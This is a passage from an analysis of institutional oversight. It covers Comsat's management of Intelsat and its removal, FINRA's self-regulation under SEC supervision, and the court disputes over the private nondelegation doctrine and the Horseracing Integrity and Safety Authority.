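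The governments also named Comsat as manager in the treaty. Comsat drafted the annual budget, recommended which satellites to build, invited bids, chose contractors, signed contracts in its own name and operated the satellites. The committee set general policy and could give Comsat specific instructions. It had to approve any contract above $500,000, and its members could inspect Comsat's accounts. But the treaty had no procedure for replacing the manager.

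Each signatory had a percentage quota that determined its share of the costs and its votes. Negotiators based the quotas on expected use, which they estimated mainly from forecasts of long-distance telephone traffic for 1968. They also counted domestic calls over more than 2,000 kilometres, which raised the American share because of places such as Hawaii and Puerto Rico. Comsat began with 61 percent. Britain had 8.4 percent, France and West Germany 6.1 percent each, and Canada 3.75 percent. A signatory needed 1.5 percent for a seat on the committee, though smaller signatories could combine their quotas to reach it.

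Ordinary questions needed only a majority of the votes cast, so Comsat could pass or defeat these proposals alone once there was a quorum. Fourteen kinds of decision needed at least 12.5 more votes than the largest member held. These included decisions on the type of satellite, budgets, large contracts, launches, user charges and Comsat's own pay as manager.

With Comsat holding 61 votes, the threshold was 73.5. The other members had 39 votes in total, so they couldn't pass anything Comsat opposed. But Comsat also needed 12.5 of those 39 votes. Canada, Australia and Japan together had 8.5, so at least one European signatory had to agree.

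The negotiators wrote an exception for decisions needed to launch the first satellites and reach global coverage. If the committee had not agreed on such a decision after 60 days, Comsat needed only 8.5 votes from others, the combined total of Canada, Australia and Japan. A united Europe could therefore delay the first satellites by two months but could not stop them if those three countries sided with Comsat. The exception did not cover user charges or Comsat's pay, so the Europeans could withhold agreement on those indefinitely.

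When new members joined, everyone's quota fell proportionally, but the newcomers' original quotas could not exceed 17 percent in total. If newcomers had used all of that, Comsat would still have had about 50.6 percent. Canada, Australia and Japan together would have fallen to about 7.1 percent, so Comsat would have needed at least one more partner to use the exception.

The committee could use its right to instruct the manager to amend proposals only with Comsat's agreement, because adopting an instruction required a majority and Comsat had the majority. Unlike the association in the lift-code model, Comsat both made most of the proposals and held most of the votes on them.

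### The members' complaint

Comsat had to earn money for its shareholders, follow American foreign policy and manage the network for all its owners. These duties could conflict when it chose a contractor. The treaty required it to buy the best equipment at the best price. It had to spread contracts among member countries, in rough proportion to their quotas, only when bids were comparable, and Comsat was the first to judge whether they were. A French or British official who thought Comsat favoured American suppliers could vote against a large contract, but would have to rely heavily on Comsat's evaluation of the bids.

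Abbott Washburn, an American negotiator, later told COMSAT History that the central issue in the talks on a permanent arrangement was whether and how to internationalize Intelsat. He said Intelsat had been "very much a creature of the United States" for six years, with Comsat running it. Washburn had represented the country that benefited, so he had little reason to exaggerate American control.

According to American negotiating papers collected in *Intelsat Documents and Position Papers, 1967-1969*, officials in Belgium, France, Germany and Switzerland also worried that a network under strong American influence could flood their countries with unwanted television programmes broadcast directly from satellites. The American paper called this concern somewhat premature because receivers would remain expensive for years. It also noted that Intelsat did not control what broadcasters transmitted.

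The United States tried to answer the complaint while keeping Comsat as manager. In October 1967 it proposed limiting any member's share of the votes to 50 percent, holding an annual assembly of all members, and putting more foreign staff in the management. Comsat would work under a contract, and members could replace it if the governing body proposed a change and the assembly approved.

This power would have been hard to use. Both bodies needed the support of members with two-thirds of the votes or investment shares, so the United States could have protected Comsat as long as it held more than a third. In February 1969 the United States still held that Comsat should remain manager for the "foreseeable future". The papers behind that position included a memorandum from Comsat itself and an FCC draft of a fallback position. The draft suggests that officials already doubted they would succeed.

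### How the members removed the manager

The 1964 treaty required the committee to report on permanent arrangements by January 1969 and the United States to call a conference within three months of the report. The governments aimed to have new rules in force by January 1970. The conference opened on time in February 1969, but the talks lasted more than two years. Washburn credited the breakthrough to a package of compromises from Japan and Australia in 1970. Governments settled the text in May 1971, and it took effect on 12 February 1973, about three years later than planned.

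The process favoured the United States in two ways. The interim rules stayed in force until new ones replaced them, so Comsat remained manager while the talks continued. The new treaty also needed ratification by countries that held two-thirds of the quotas, and no group could reach that total without the United States. Washington could have kept the old arrangement by refusing to ratify the new treaty, but it accepted the treaty even though it removed Comsat as manager.

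MacAskill and Hadshar argue that the United States chose an international network largely to win influence in developing countries and a propaganda victory over the Soviet Union. It also needed foreign countries to build ground stations or let American companies build them. Insisting on Comsat would have put these aims at risk, and the United States had already agreed in writing that all members should help set policy under the permanent rules.

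The new treaty, published by the United Nations as *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (1981), divided the work among four bodies. Governments met in the Assembly of Parties, with one vote each, to consider general policy, decide on treaty amendments, and confirm the chief executive's appointment. The telecommunications organizations that governments had designated met separately, also with one vote each, and set general rules on charges and access. A Board of Governors, with about 20 members and votes weighted by use of the system, controlled budgets, contracts and satellites. The fourth body was a permanent staff under a director general.

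None of these bodies could interfere with another's powers. Governments in the Assembly could recommend that the Board choose a different satellite, for example, but could not overturn its choice. The Board had to consider the recommendation and report the reasons for its decision. A government could still influence the Board through the company or agency it had designated, using whatever powers its own law provided. The United States therefore kept its influence over Comsat's votes, but those votes now counted for less.

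No governor could cast more than 40 percent of the votes, however much of the network its country used, and the other governors divided any excess equally. Major decisions could pass in two ways. The first required at least four governors with two-thirds of the votes, so Comsat could block it with its 40 percent. The second required all but three governors, whatever their share of the votes. On a board of 20, 17 governors could pass a decision this way, so Comsat needed three others to join it in blocking one.

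| | Interim rules (1964) | US proposal (1967) | Permanent rules (1973) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on one member's votes | None | 50 percent | 40 percent |
| Votes for major decisions | 12.5 more than the largest member has | Two-thirds | Two-thirds from at least four governors, or all governors except three |
| Manager | Comsat | Comsat, under contract | Comsat for six years, then a permanent international staff |
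| Could the United States alone keep Comsat as manager? | Yes | Yes, with more than a third of the shares | No, after the six years |

The treaty ended Comsat's management in stages. At first, a secretary general took over legal and administrative work while Comsat kept technical and operational management under a six-year contract. The secretary general could observe Comsat's major contract negotiations but could not take part in them or supervise Comsat. A director general had to take office by the end of 1976 and supervise Comsat until the contract expired in February 1979. Meanwhile, the Board had to study permanent arrangements and commission reports from at least three management consultants from different parts of the world.

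The gradual handover addressed the problem of lost expertise. In 1973 nobody else had run a global satellite network, so dismissing Comsat abruptly might have damaged the service. The members had six years to build a staff, and after a fixed date Comsat could no longer claim to be indispensable. NTIA, by contrast, used ICANN's extension in 2012 only to get better terms from ICANN.

### Why members accepted Comsat for so long

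The service was probably the strongest reason. Intelsat launched its first satellite in 1965 and reached every continent in 1969, in time to broadcast the moon landing. That was about two years later than the treaty's target, but only five years after the agreement. Members also earned a return on their investment and could use inventions from jointly funded work royalty-free. These benefits are grounds for output legitimacy, and they gave foreign telephone authorities a direct interest in Comsat's success.

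MacAskill and Hadshar report that the committee made most decisions unanimously under the interim rules. Comsat may have taken account of the other members' views before making proposals, or members may have seen little point in voting against a company with 61 percent. European governments had considered threatening to build a rival system, but realized that they lacked the technology. They could leave Intelsat with three months' notice, but had no comparable system to join. Under Buchanan and Keohane's standard, consent given with so little choice is weak evidence of legitimacy.

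European governments found these unequal terms easier to accept in 1964 because they had been promised a renegotiation and expected to replace the agreement within about six years, once they had gained experience and technical knowledge. The deadline slipped, but it obliged the United States to hold the talks while it still had a majority. The United States had no comparable deadline to end its role in the root zone.

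Members never accepted Comsat's double role to the same degree. In the permanent treaty they kept votes weighted by use and allowed the largest user up to 40 percent, but they ended Comsat's management. They apparently objected less to a large American vote than to having the manager cast it. The 15 years from 1964 to 1979 therefore overstate how long members accepted the arrangement, because by the last six years they had already scheduled the end of Comsat's management.

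### Privatization

Comsat lost the management of Intelsat but remained the American signatory. A U.S. Senate report from shortly before privatization describes Comsat as the sole American owner and investor in Intelsat, with an exclusive franchise. Domestic satellite systems had begun to compete with Intelsat in the 1970s and regional ones in the 1980s, and undersea fibre-optic cables took much of its telephone traffic in the 1990s. In 1997 testimony, Gleason, an NTIA official, estimated that companies would launch 76 commercial satellites that year and said that negotiations over reform had not moved quickly or smoothly.

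Intelsat had to charge all users the same rate for the same type of service, so when competition forced it to cut prices on routes between rich countries, it had to cut them for poorer countries too. Poorer countries had few alternatives, and Intelsat could otherwise have charged them much more. MacAskill and Hadshar attribute its privatization in 2001 largely to losing the support of developed countries. Rich countries could now buy similar services elsewhere, so they had less reason to maintain an intergovernmental body. The end of the Cold War had also weakened Washington's interest in using satellites to win over developing countries. Poorer countries benefited more from the uniform charges, but they had fewer votes on Intelsat's board because they used the network less.

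## FINRA: brokers' self-regulation under the Securities and Exchange Commission

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private nonprofit that writes rules for American brokerage firms, inspects the firms and punishes violations. In 2025 it oversaw about 3,200 firms and more than 630,000 people registered with them. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that regulates securities markets, can block or rewrite FINRA's rules and reduce its punishments. The SEC can also end FINRA's registration, whereas Intelsat's members could replace Comsat only by negotiating a new treaty.

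### A club that brokers must join

The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 put stock exchanges under federal supervision, but many brokers traded outside them. The Maloney Act of June 1938 added a section on associations of these brokers. Under the current U.S. Code, an association registers by sending the SEC an application that contains its rules. The National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD) registered in 1939. It became FINRA in 2007, when it took over the New York Stock Exchange's regulation of member firms.

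At first, brokers could choose whether to join. From the 1960s the SEC directly supervised firms that did not join, but in 1983 Congress ended that programme and required nearly every firm that deals with the public to become a member. A firm that FINRA expels therefore generally has to leave the business. Because brokers could not refuse to join, they have less reason than members of an ordinary club to feel bound by the rules they agreed to.

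The industry pays for nearly all of FINRA's work. According to FINRA's *2025 Annual Financial Report* (2026), operating revenue was $1.66 billion. About 60 percent came from regulatory fees on member firms, 23 percent from charges for services such as registration and examinations, and 17 percent from contract work, mostly for other regulators. FINRA also keeps the fines it imposes, $77.6 million in 2025, but leaves them out of its operating budget and can spend them only on certain purposes, such as investor education.

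FINRA's board has 22 seats: ten for the industry, eleven for the public and one for the chief executive. In September 2024, twelve of the 23 governors were public, so the public share has gone from a narrow majority to exactly half. Member firms elect seven of the industry governors. The board appoints the other governors, including all the public ones, from candidates chosen by its nominating committee. By contrast, the US president appointed three of Comsat's directors.

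Public governors must have no material business relationship with a brokerage firm or a self-regulator, but they may have had one before. In 2026 they included a former chief financial officer of the investment bank Piper Sandler, a retired chief information officer of Morgan Stanley, and two former directors of the SEC division that oversees trading. The chair was an executive of the brokerage firm Raymond James.

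### One rule, from proposal to approval

For years FINRA required customers who often used borrowed money to buy and sell stocks within a day to keep at least $25,000 in their accounts. It replaced this rule with new standards for borrowing during the trading day, which took effect on 4 June (FINRA, 2026). The change affected small investors, who could lose money faster, and the firms that earn money from their trades.

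FINRA's board first approves a change of this kind, as it did with five other proposals in March 2026. FINRA then files the text with the SEC under section 19(b) of the Exchange Act, explaining the change's basis and purpose. The SEC publishes a notice, and anyone may comment. The U.S. Code's *Registration, responsibilities, and oversight of self-regulatory organizations* gives the SEC 15 days after FINRA posts its notice of the filing online to send the notice to the Federal Register, the government's official journal. If the SEC misses that deadline, the later deadlines run from the day of FINRA's posting.

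Within 45 days of publishing a proposed FINRA rule, the SEC must approve it, disapprove it or begin proceedings on whether to disapprove it. The SEC can take another 45 days if it publishes its reasons or FINRA agrees. If it begins proceedings, it must tell FINRA the grounds for disapproval it is considering and offer a hearing. It must then decide within 180 days of publication, or 240 with an extension. If the SEC misses either deadline, the law treats the rule as approved.

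This reverses the default in the lift-code model, where the ministry's silence blocked a new edition. The SEC has five seats, so if one is vacant and the other commissioners split two to two, a contested rule could take effect without majority support.

The SEC's grounds for refusal are also limited. It must approve a proposed rule if it finds the rule consistent with the Exchange Act, and otherwise must disapprove it. Commissioners cannot legally refuse a consistent margin rule just because they would have preferred a different one. The Act's aims, such as protecting investors, are broad enough to leave them considerable room for judgment. Still, the US veto over the root zone had no comparable limit.

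Other rules take effect as soon as FINRA files them, including fees, interpretations of existing rules, and rules concerned only with FINRA's administration. The SEC then has 60 days to suspend the rule change, and if it does, it must begin proceedings on whether to disapprove the change. A suspension does not undo anything FINRA did under the rule before it. FINRA can therefore start charging a new fee before the SEC has decided whether the fee is lawful.

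### The power to rewrite, and other reserved powers

The SEC may also "abrogate, add to, and delete from" FINRA's rules, which gives it full power to amend them, but the procedure is burdensome. The SEC must publish its proposed text with reasons, take written comments, hear people in person and keep a transcript. It must also identify the facts behind its decision and explain how it resolved any dispute about them. The resulting rule is legally a FINRA rule, not an SEC rule.

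Courts have limited this power as well. In 1988 the SEC used it to stop exchanges and NASD from listing companies that reduced existing shareholders' voting rights. In 1990 a federal appeals court struck down the rule in *Business Roundtable v. SEC*, holding that the SEC had no authority to regulate how companies divide votes among shareholders.

The SEC's most drastic power over FINRA is to suspend its registration for up to a year or revoke it. The SEC has never revoked it, and if it did, it would need somebody else to do the work of FINRA's about 3,700 employees. It can also censure FINRA, limit its activities or remove its officers and directors. In 1996 it censured FINRA's predecessor, NASD, for failing to police dealers whose pricing practices had cost investors money on Nasdaq, the stock market NASD then owned. The settlement required NASD to give outsiders a larger place on its board.

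| SEC power | What the SEC must do to use it | If the SEC does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Reject an ordinary rule | Open proceedings, offer a hearing and issue an order on time | The rule takes effect |
| Suspend a rule effective on filing | Act within 60 days, then open proceedings | The rule stays in force |
| Rewrite a rule | Publish a text and reasons, and hear objections | FINRA's text stands |
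| Reduce or cancel a punishment | Review the case and make findings | The punishment stands |
| Revoke registration | Establish serious failings after a hearing | FINRA continues |

SEC inaction favours FINRA in every row, so it matters how often the SEC acts. FINRA's *Key Statistics* counts disciplinary cases, advertisements reviewed and referrals to other authorities, but not proposals that the SEC rejected or rewrote. Even a complete count of rejections would understate the SEC's influence, because FINRA can amend or withdraw a proposal when the SEC's staff object to it.

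### One disciplinary case, from hearing panel to federal court

In 2006 John Saad, a manager at a brokerage firm in Atlanta, claimed expenses for a business trip he had not taken. His employer dismissed him. FINRA brought a case, and a hearing panel barred him from the industry. These panels normally consist of a FINRA hearing officer and two people from the industry. Saad appealed to the National Adjudicatory Council, FINRA's appeals body, which has members from inside and outside the industry. The council upheld the bar, and so did the SEC.

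Saad then took the case to the federal appeals court in Washington, which sent it back in 2013 because the SEC had not considered possible mitigating factors, including his dismissal. FINRA and the SEC upheld the bar again. In 2017, after a Supreme Court decision on a related question, the court asked the SEC to reconsider whether the bar was punitive. The SEC concluded that the bar served to protect investors, and the court let it stand in 2020, 14 years after the false claims.

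A broker normally has 30 days to ask the SEC to review a FINRA punishment, which stays in force during the review unless the SEC orders otherwise. The SEC checks whether the broker did what FINRA found, whether that conduct broke the rules, and whether FINRA applied the rules consistently with the Act's purposes. It can cancel or reduce an excessive punishment, but it cannot impose a heavier one under the review provision.

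This route therefore protects brokers from overly harsh punishment but does little for investors who think FINRA was too lenient. If FINRA never brings a case, there is no punishment to review. The SEC can itself take action against the broker, or censure FINRA for failing, without good reason, to enforce the rules, but a cheated customer cannot force it to do either. Some firms have argued in court that, even with the existing review, FINRA has more power than the private nondelegation doctrine allows, which is also the issue in the horseracing cases.

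### Madoff and Stanford

FINRA's worst known failures were of this second kind. Bernard Madoff, a former chairman of Nasdaq, ran the largest Ponzi scheme ever discovered, paying earlier investors with money from later ones. In its *Testimony Before the Committee on Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs*, FINRA said that it or NASD had examined Madoff's brokerage business at least every other year for two decades, and had separately examined the firm's trading every year from 1997. None of these examinations uncovered the fraud, which Madoff ran through an investment advisory business. FINRA also failed to detect Allen Stanford's long-running fraud, which InvestmentNews' *Finra must review its exam process for broker-dealers* (2009) put at $7.2 billion.

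FINRA's board asked a special committee to investigate. Bowsher, Brown and colleagues (2009), in *Report of the 2009 Special Review Committee on FINRA's Examination Program*, recommended making fraud detection a core part of examinations and clarifying and expanding FINRA's jurisdiction. They also urged FINRA to stop relying almost entirely on data supplied by member firms, as Investment Executive reported. An examiner who checks a dishonest firm's records only against the firm's other records can easily miss invented trades. FINRA's chief executive, Richard Ketchum, acknowledged shortcomings in the programme.

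The SEC, a public agency, made the same mistake as FINRA, so industry capture is at best a partial explanation for the failure. A review for the SEC's inspector general (2009) found that the agency's examiners had not obtained independent data to verify the trading volume on Madoff's client statements. If they had, they would probably have discovered that the trades were fictitious. They had also closed their work with many questions unresolved. But FINRA's closeness to the market did not help it detect the fraud, and having two regulators provided little protection when both relied on what the firm told them.

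### How closely the SEC watches FINRA

After the financial crisis, Congress told GAO, its audit office, to examine the SEC's oversight of FINRA every three years. The first report, in 2012, found that the SEC had "conducted limited or no oversight" of FINRA's governance and executive pay, according to InvestmentNews' *GAO calls on SEC to beef up Finra oversight*. The report also recommended that FINRA review whether its existing rules worked. The SEC could therefore have approved every rule carefully without knowing what the rules achieved.

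Oversight later became more regular. GAO's *SEC Could Take Further Actions to Help Achieve Its FINRA Oversight Goals* (2021) counted 69 SEC reviews of FINRA in fiscal years 2018 to 2020. These typically examined FINRA's policies and procedures and whether FINRA followed them. GAO's *SEC's Oversight of the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority* (2024) counted 21 programme inspections over the next three years. The two figures cover different kinds of work, so they do not show a decline. The inspections covered eight of the ten areas Congress listed, and the SEC examined the other two separately. The SEC reported meeting its new performance goals, one of which concerned how often FINRA agreed to correct problems the SEC found.

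Outsiders cannot judge whether those problems were serious. The 2021 report left out the number and type of findings because the SEC considered them confidential, and Financial Planning's *SEC blocks details of FINRA exams, again* describes the same secrecy around the 2024 report. Confidentiality may make a regulator franker with its inspectors, but it conflicts with Buchanan and Keohane's demand for usable information, because outsiders can learn how many times the SEC inspected FINRA but not what it made FINRA change.

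### Supervision the state could not afford, or capture

The first argument for self-regulation is its scale. In 2025 FINRA processed an average of 885 billion market events a day, carried out 970 routine examinations of firms and worked on more than 6,500 other examinations and investigations. It monitored trading across 35 exchanges and referred 1,729 cases to the SEC and other authorities. About two-thirds of its spending went on pay and benefits. FINRA argues that it does this at no cost to taxpayers, and that members contribute expertise by commenting on rules, sitting on committees and judging some disciplinary cases. The SEC's own programme for non-members ended in 1983, which also suggests that Congress was reluctant to pay federal staff to supervise brokers directly.

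Industry funding is a weaker argument for a private regulator than it looks, because the government can also charge the industry for regulation, without giving it seats on the regulator's board. FINRA also collects a transaction fee at a rate set by the SEC and passes the proceeds to the Treasury. The rate was $27.80 per million dollars traded until it fell to zero in May 2025. A private body does have the advantage of freedom from federal pay scales and Congress's annual spending decisions, which may matter a great deal when it has to compete with banks for programmers.

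Critics can point to who governs FINRA and how it has recently used its money. In 2025 the board approved $150 million in rebates to member firms, while buyouts and a reorganization cut the staff from about 4,200 to 3,700. FINRA attributes its strong revenue to heavy trading and high industry earnings, and the staff cuts barely reduced its costs that year because it made one-off payments to departing employees. Even so, the board chose to return money to the firms FINRA regulates rather than spend it on supervising them.

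The enforcement figures are mixed:

| FINRA sanctions | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firms expelled | 2 | 1 | 7 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| People barred | 246 | 269 | 227 | 178 | 182 | 187 |
| People suspended | 375 | 386 | 328 | 257 | 354 | 235 |
| Restitution ordered ($ million) | 25.2 | 47.0 | 26.2 | 7.5 | 24.0 | 17.1 |

Bars and suspensions are well below their 2021 levels, though bars have risen slightly since 2023. InvestmentNews' *FINRA last year continued its decline in regulatory actions against broker-dealers* (2026) reports that the law firm Eversheds Sutherland, which counts cases differently from FINRA, found 431 disciplinary actions in 2025, down 22 percent from 552 the year before. Fines of $1 million or more fell from 15 to 10, according to ThinkAdvisor (2026). FINRA may be bringing fewer cases because it has become more lenient, because firms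 are behaving better or because more problems are settled informally. The decline also came as the Trump administration was reducing regulation generally, so a public agency might have brought fewer cases too.

Not all firms feel that they control FINRA. InvestmentNews' *Small B-Ds still get plenty of FINRA's ire* (2026) describes a long-standing complaint among executives of small firms that FINRA targets them because they lack the resources to fight back. If they are right, gentler treatment of large firms is a greater danger than capture of FINRA by the industry as a whole. Small firms do elect three governors, the same number as large firms.

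A review that FINRA published in June 2026 shows how hard it can be to tell capture from fairness. In it, the former SEC commissioner Troy Paredes and the law professor Paul Eckert made 24 recommendations on enforcement. According to National Law Review's *FINRA Considers Substantial Changes to Enforcement Program*, they would answer many of the member firms' old complaints. FINRA would consult a firm before demanding documents, a neutral official could hear objections to the demand, and FINRA could no longer investigate some violations more than five years old. A person facing the loss of a career has a strong claim to some of these protections. But the changes, which defrauded customers did not ask for, could also slow the search for evidence in a fraud like Stanford's.

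On 20 November 2026, the SEC proposed taking direct control of the Consolidated Audit Trail, a database that tracks orders and trades in American stocks and options. FINRA and the exchanges own it jointly, and a FINRA subsidiary operates it. The SEC (2026) cited cost overruns and problems with funding and governance, and intends to pay its own costs from money appropriated by Congress. It may still hire an outside operator under a government contract. National Law Review's *Letting the CAT in* counts 29 self-regulators among the current owners, and their number was part of the problem. The takeover would be a partial withdrawal of recognition, which the SEC can attempt because the database already exists and could keep running under new control.

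*FINRA Seeks to Reverse Public-Majority Governance Rules* (2026), a post on the blog Bureaucracy Times, reported in November that FINRA had asked the SEC to approve an industry majority on its board, reversing safeguards that followed the 1996 case. If that account is correct, the SEC must decide whether an industry-controlled board is consistent with the Exchange Act. Under the ordinary procedure, the change would also take effect if the SEC did not act by the deadline.

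## The horseracing authority: how much control courts say a government must keep

When Congress put a private nonprofit in charge of thoroughbred racing's rules in 2020, it copied much of FINRA's design but left out the SEC's power to rewrite the private body's rules. Associations of horse owners and trainers sued, as did several states. Three federal appeals courts have since ruled on how much control a government must keep over such a body, and they agree about rulemaking but not about enforcement.

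### The coal cases

The private nondelegation doctrine requires a private body with government power to be subordinate to a public agency. It covers both the lawmaking power that the US Constitution gives to Congress and the executive power it gives to the president. In *State of Oklahoma et al. v. United States et al* (2025), the Sixth Circuit, the appeals court for Kentucky, Ohio and two other states, explains the doctrine mainly through two disputes over coal.

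A 1935 federal law let the larger coal producers set wages and working hours that also bound their competitors. The Supreme Court struck this down in *Carter v. Carter Coal Co.* (1936) as "delegation in its most obnoxious form" because private firms had the final say and could use it against rivals.

Congress then gave a federal commission power over coal prices. Producers still proposed prices, but the commission could approve, reject or change them. The Court upheld this version in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal Co. v. Adkins* (1940) because the producers functioned "subordinately" to the commission, under its "authority and surveillance". Lower courts still use those words as the test.

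An industry may write the first draft of a federal rule if a public agency controls the final text. The Sixth Circuit treated this subordination to the agency as a minimum requirement. It left open whether subordination is always enough, because both sides accepted it as the test.

### A private regulator for racing

Before 2020, 38 state systems regulated American horseracing. The Horseracing Integrity and Safety Act gave national responsibility for thoroughbred racing to the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority, a nonprofit incorporated in Delaware shortly before the law passed. Five of its nine directors must come from outside the industry and four from inside it. A nominating committee chose the first directors and recommends people for vacancies, so no public official appoints any of them.

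The racing industry pays for the Authority through fees. Anyone who owns, trains or treats a horse for the races it covers must register and agree to obey its rules, which override state law. The Authority's track-safety programme began in July 2022 and its anti-doping programme in May 2023, according to *Off to the Races* (2026), an overview by the law firm FBT Gibbons.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which mainly handles competition and consumer protection, supervises the Authority. The Authority sends each proposed rule to the FTC, which publishes it for comment and then has 60 days to approve or reject it. No rule takes effect without the FTC's approval, whereas FINRA's rules can take effect if the SEC misses its deadline.

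Under the original Act, however, the FTC had to approve any rule that was consistent with the Act and with rules it had already approved. Unlike the ministry in the lift-code example, it could not refuse a rule because it wanted a different policy. It could issue temporary rules of its own only for good cause, to protect horses or the integrity of the sport. When people objected to the Authority's limits on horseshoes, the FTC replied that it had no power to question the Authority's views. In *National Horsemen's Benevolent and Protective Association v. Black*, Judge Stuart Kyle Duncan (2026) used this exchange to show how weak the FTC's position had been.

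### Why amendment power settled the dispute over rules

In November 2022 the Fifth Circuit, the appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, held the Act unconstitutional because the Authority made the final decisions on policy. The next month Congress amended the Act to let the FTC "abrogate, add to, and modify" the Authority's rules, which is almost exactly the SEC's power over FINRA. In January 2023 the FTC announced that it could make its own policy choices.

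The Sixth Circuit upheld the amended Act in March 2023. The Fifth Circuit upheld the rulemaking part in July 2024, and the Eighth Circuit did the same that September. All three reasoned that the FTC could now change the Authority's rules on policy grounds, so the Authority no longer had final say over them.

The challengers objected that the Authority still wrote the first draft, and that the FTC still had to approve any draft consistent with the Act. Duncan answered that the problem had been the FTC's lack of power to second-guess the first draft, not the Authority's writing it, and that the FTC now had that power. A proposal must also be consistent with rules the FTC has approved, so the FTC can write its policy into a rule and reject later proposals that conflict with it.

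The challengers also objected that a bad rule might bind people for months while the FTC prepares a replacement, because the FTC can amend a rule only after the Authority has issued it. The Fifth and Sixth Circuits both answered that the FTC could postpone when new rules take effect. The Sixth Circuit added that the 60 days begin only when the FTC publishes a proposal, and that the Act sets no deadline for publication. The FTC could therefore hold a proposal back until its own version was ready.

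Neither court required proof that the FTC had done any of this. The plaintiffs had brought facial challenges, which succeed only if a law is invalid in every possible application.

The reasoning depends on the FTC having the power to amend the Authority's rules, and much less on its willingness or ability to use it. As in the lift-code model, amendment power is less useful the harder it is to exercise, and an agency that mostly works on mergers and consumer fraud may find it hard to write and defend a rule on horse medication. The Sixth Circuit expected the Authority to heed the threat of amendment, and it probably does when the FTC has strong views. But the libertarian Cato Institute's *Private Entities That Wield Public Power Aren't Exempt from the Appointments Clause* points out that until the FTC acts, the Authority's rules bind people just as they did before the FTC gained this power.

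### One doping case and the dispute over enforcement

The Authority contracts with the Horseracing Integrity and Welfare Unit (HIWU), an arm of the company Drug Free Sport International, to enforce its anti-doping rules. HIWU can test horses without notice, investigate people and charge them. Trainers can be liable for a banned substance in a horse even without evidence that they knew about it.

A trainer who contests a charge goes first to arbitration, and the arbitrator's decision counts as the Authority's. The trainer can then ask an administrative law judge to consider the case anew, and can ask the FTC to review the judge's decision. The penalty applies during these reviews unless the judge or the FTC suspends it.

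Duncan describes a veterinarian whose trailer the Authority's investigators searched two weeks after a ban on a substance began, finding two buckets of it. The Authority fined him $5,000 and barred him from practice for 14 months, though it accepted that he had bought the substance long before the ban, had forgotten it was there and had not tried to use it on a horse. The administrative law judge upheld the penalty, and the FTC declined to review it.

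The Fifth Circuit held in July 2024, and again in June 2026, that this system is unconstitutional. Investigating, searching, charging, fining and suing are all executive acts, and the Authority can do all of these without asking the FTC. The FTC's review comes too late to control most of them. Even if the FTC had cancelled the veterinarian's fine, investigators would already have searched his trailer. People who settle for a smaller penalty may never get a decision from the FTC at all. The Authority can also ask a federal court to order a trainer or racetrack to stop a violation, and the Act gives the FTC no part in that lawsuit before or afterwards.

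The Sixth Circuit upheld the same provisions in 2023 and 2025. It reasoned that the FTC can suspend any penalty, review the whole case afresh and cancel the penalty before it becomes final. The FTC could also use its amendment power to restrict the Authority's investigations, for example by forbidding overly broad demands for documents.

The Sixth Circuit conceded that the Authority seemed to have more freedom in enforcement than in rulemaking. But a facial challenge fails if the Authority can lawfully apply the statute in some cases. For example, if a camera films a jockey whipping a horse too often, the Authority needs no search, and the only dispute is over the penalty, which the FTC can review. The court also noted in December 2025 that the Authority had never used its power to sue.

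The Eighth Circuit reached the same result in September 2024. Judge Raymond Gruender dissented on enforcement, agreeing with the Fifth Circuit.

The courts disagree partly about what the FTC can do by rule. The Fifth Circuit thought the FTC could not require the Authority to get permission before suing or searching, because Congress gave those decisions to the Authority and an agency cannot rewrite a statute. The court said the FTC could require probable cause for a search, but a private body would still decide whether to carry one out. The Sixth Circuit thought the FTC's rulemaking power was broad enough to control an overzealous Authority.

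The Fifth Circuit has the stronger argument about searches, since later review cannot undo them, but the Sixth Circuit has the stronger argument about fines, which the FTC can suspend before anyone pays. Courts could accept both arguments if they judged each power separately, but the plaintiffs brought facial challenges, which asked the courts to judge the whole system.

The Authority also relied on older decisions that upheld FINRA. Duncan replied that those decisions had not considered a nondelegation challenge to executive power, and that the FTC, unlike the SEC, cannot enforce the rules itself, remove directors or withdraw recognition. The Act assigns the work to the Authority by name, and only the Authority's board can remove its directors. Duncan expressed no opinion on whether FINRA's own arrangement is constitutional.

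### Expulsion from FINRA, and a fund for telephone service

A different appeals court, the D.C. Circuit, considered part of that question in *Alpine Securities v. FINRA* in November 2024. FINRA had ordered Alpine, a brokerage firm, to stop certain conduct, and then started a fast procedure to expel it for disobeying. The expulsion would have taken effect before the SEC reviewed it, so Alpine could have been out of business by the time the SEC decided.

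The court held that Alpine would probably succeed in showing that this violated the private nondelegation doctrine. It barred FINRA from expelling the firm until the SEC had a chance to review the decision, but let FINRA's hearing go ahead. The ruling was preliminary and concerned expulsion, so it did not settle whether smaller penalties can take effect before review. But it suggests that the timing of review matters most when a penalty is hard to reverse.

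The Supreme Court returned to the doctrine in June 2025, in *FCC v. Consumers' Research*. Telephone companies pay into a fund that subsidizes service in poor and rural areas. A private company helps the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) manage the fund and estimates how much money it will need. The Court approved the arrangement. The FCC appoints the company's board, approves its budget, sets the rules it must follow and can review its decisions afresh. The company's estimates have no legal effect until the FCC accepts them.

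In October 2024 the Supreme Court suspended the Fifth Circuit's ruling, the Daily Racing Form reported. The Court held three horseracing petitions while it considered *Consumers' Research*. On 30 June 2025, three days after deciding that case, it set aside all three appeals courts' judgments and told those courts to reconsider them.

The Fifth and Sixth Circuits each found support in the new decision for their earlier holdings. In December 2025, the Sixth Circuit stressed that the Supreme Court had counted the FCC's power to review decisions afresh as a sign of control, and that the FTC has the same power over penalties. Duncan, writing for the Fifth Circuit in June 2026, stressed that the telephone company only makes recommendations, while the Authority's subpoenas and searches affect people at once. Texas pointed out that the FTC neither appoints the Authority's board nor approves its budget.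 Duncan thought that, for rulemaking, this mattered much less than the FTC's final say over the rules.

The Fifth Circuit suspended its own ruling, so the Act stayed in force in most of the area it covers. As of July 2026, the Eighth Circuit had not issued a new decision, according to FBT Gibbons. Oklahoma and its allies petitioned the Supreme Court on 15 May to review the Sixth Circuit's decision (docket, *Oklahoma, et al., Petitioners v. United States, et al*, 2026). The Justice Department responded in August. *Brief for the Federal Respondents* (Sauer, Shumate and colleagues, 2026) agrees with the Sixth Circuit on who is in charge, describing the Authority as a private entity that proposes rules and assists the FTC.

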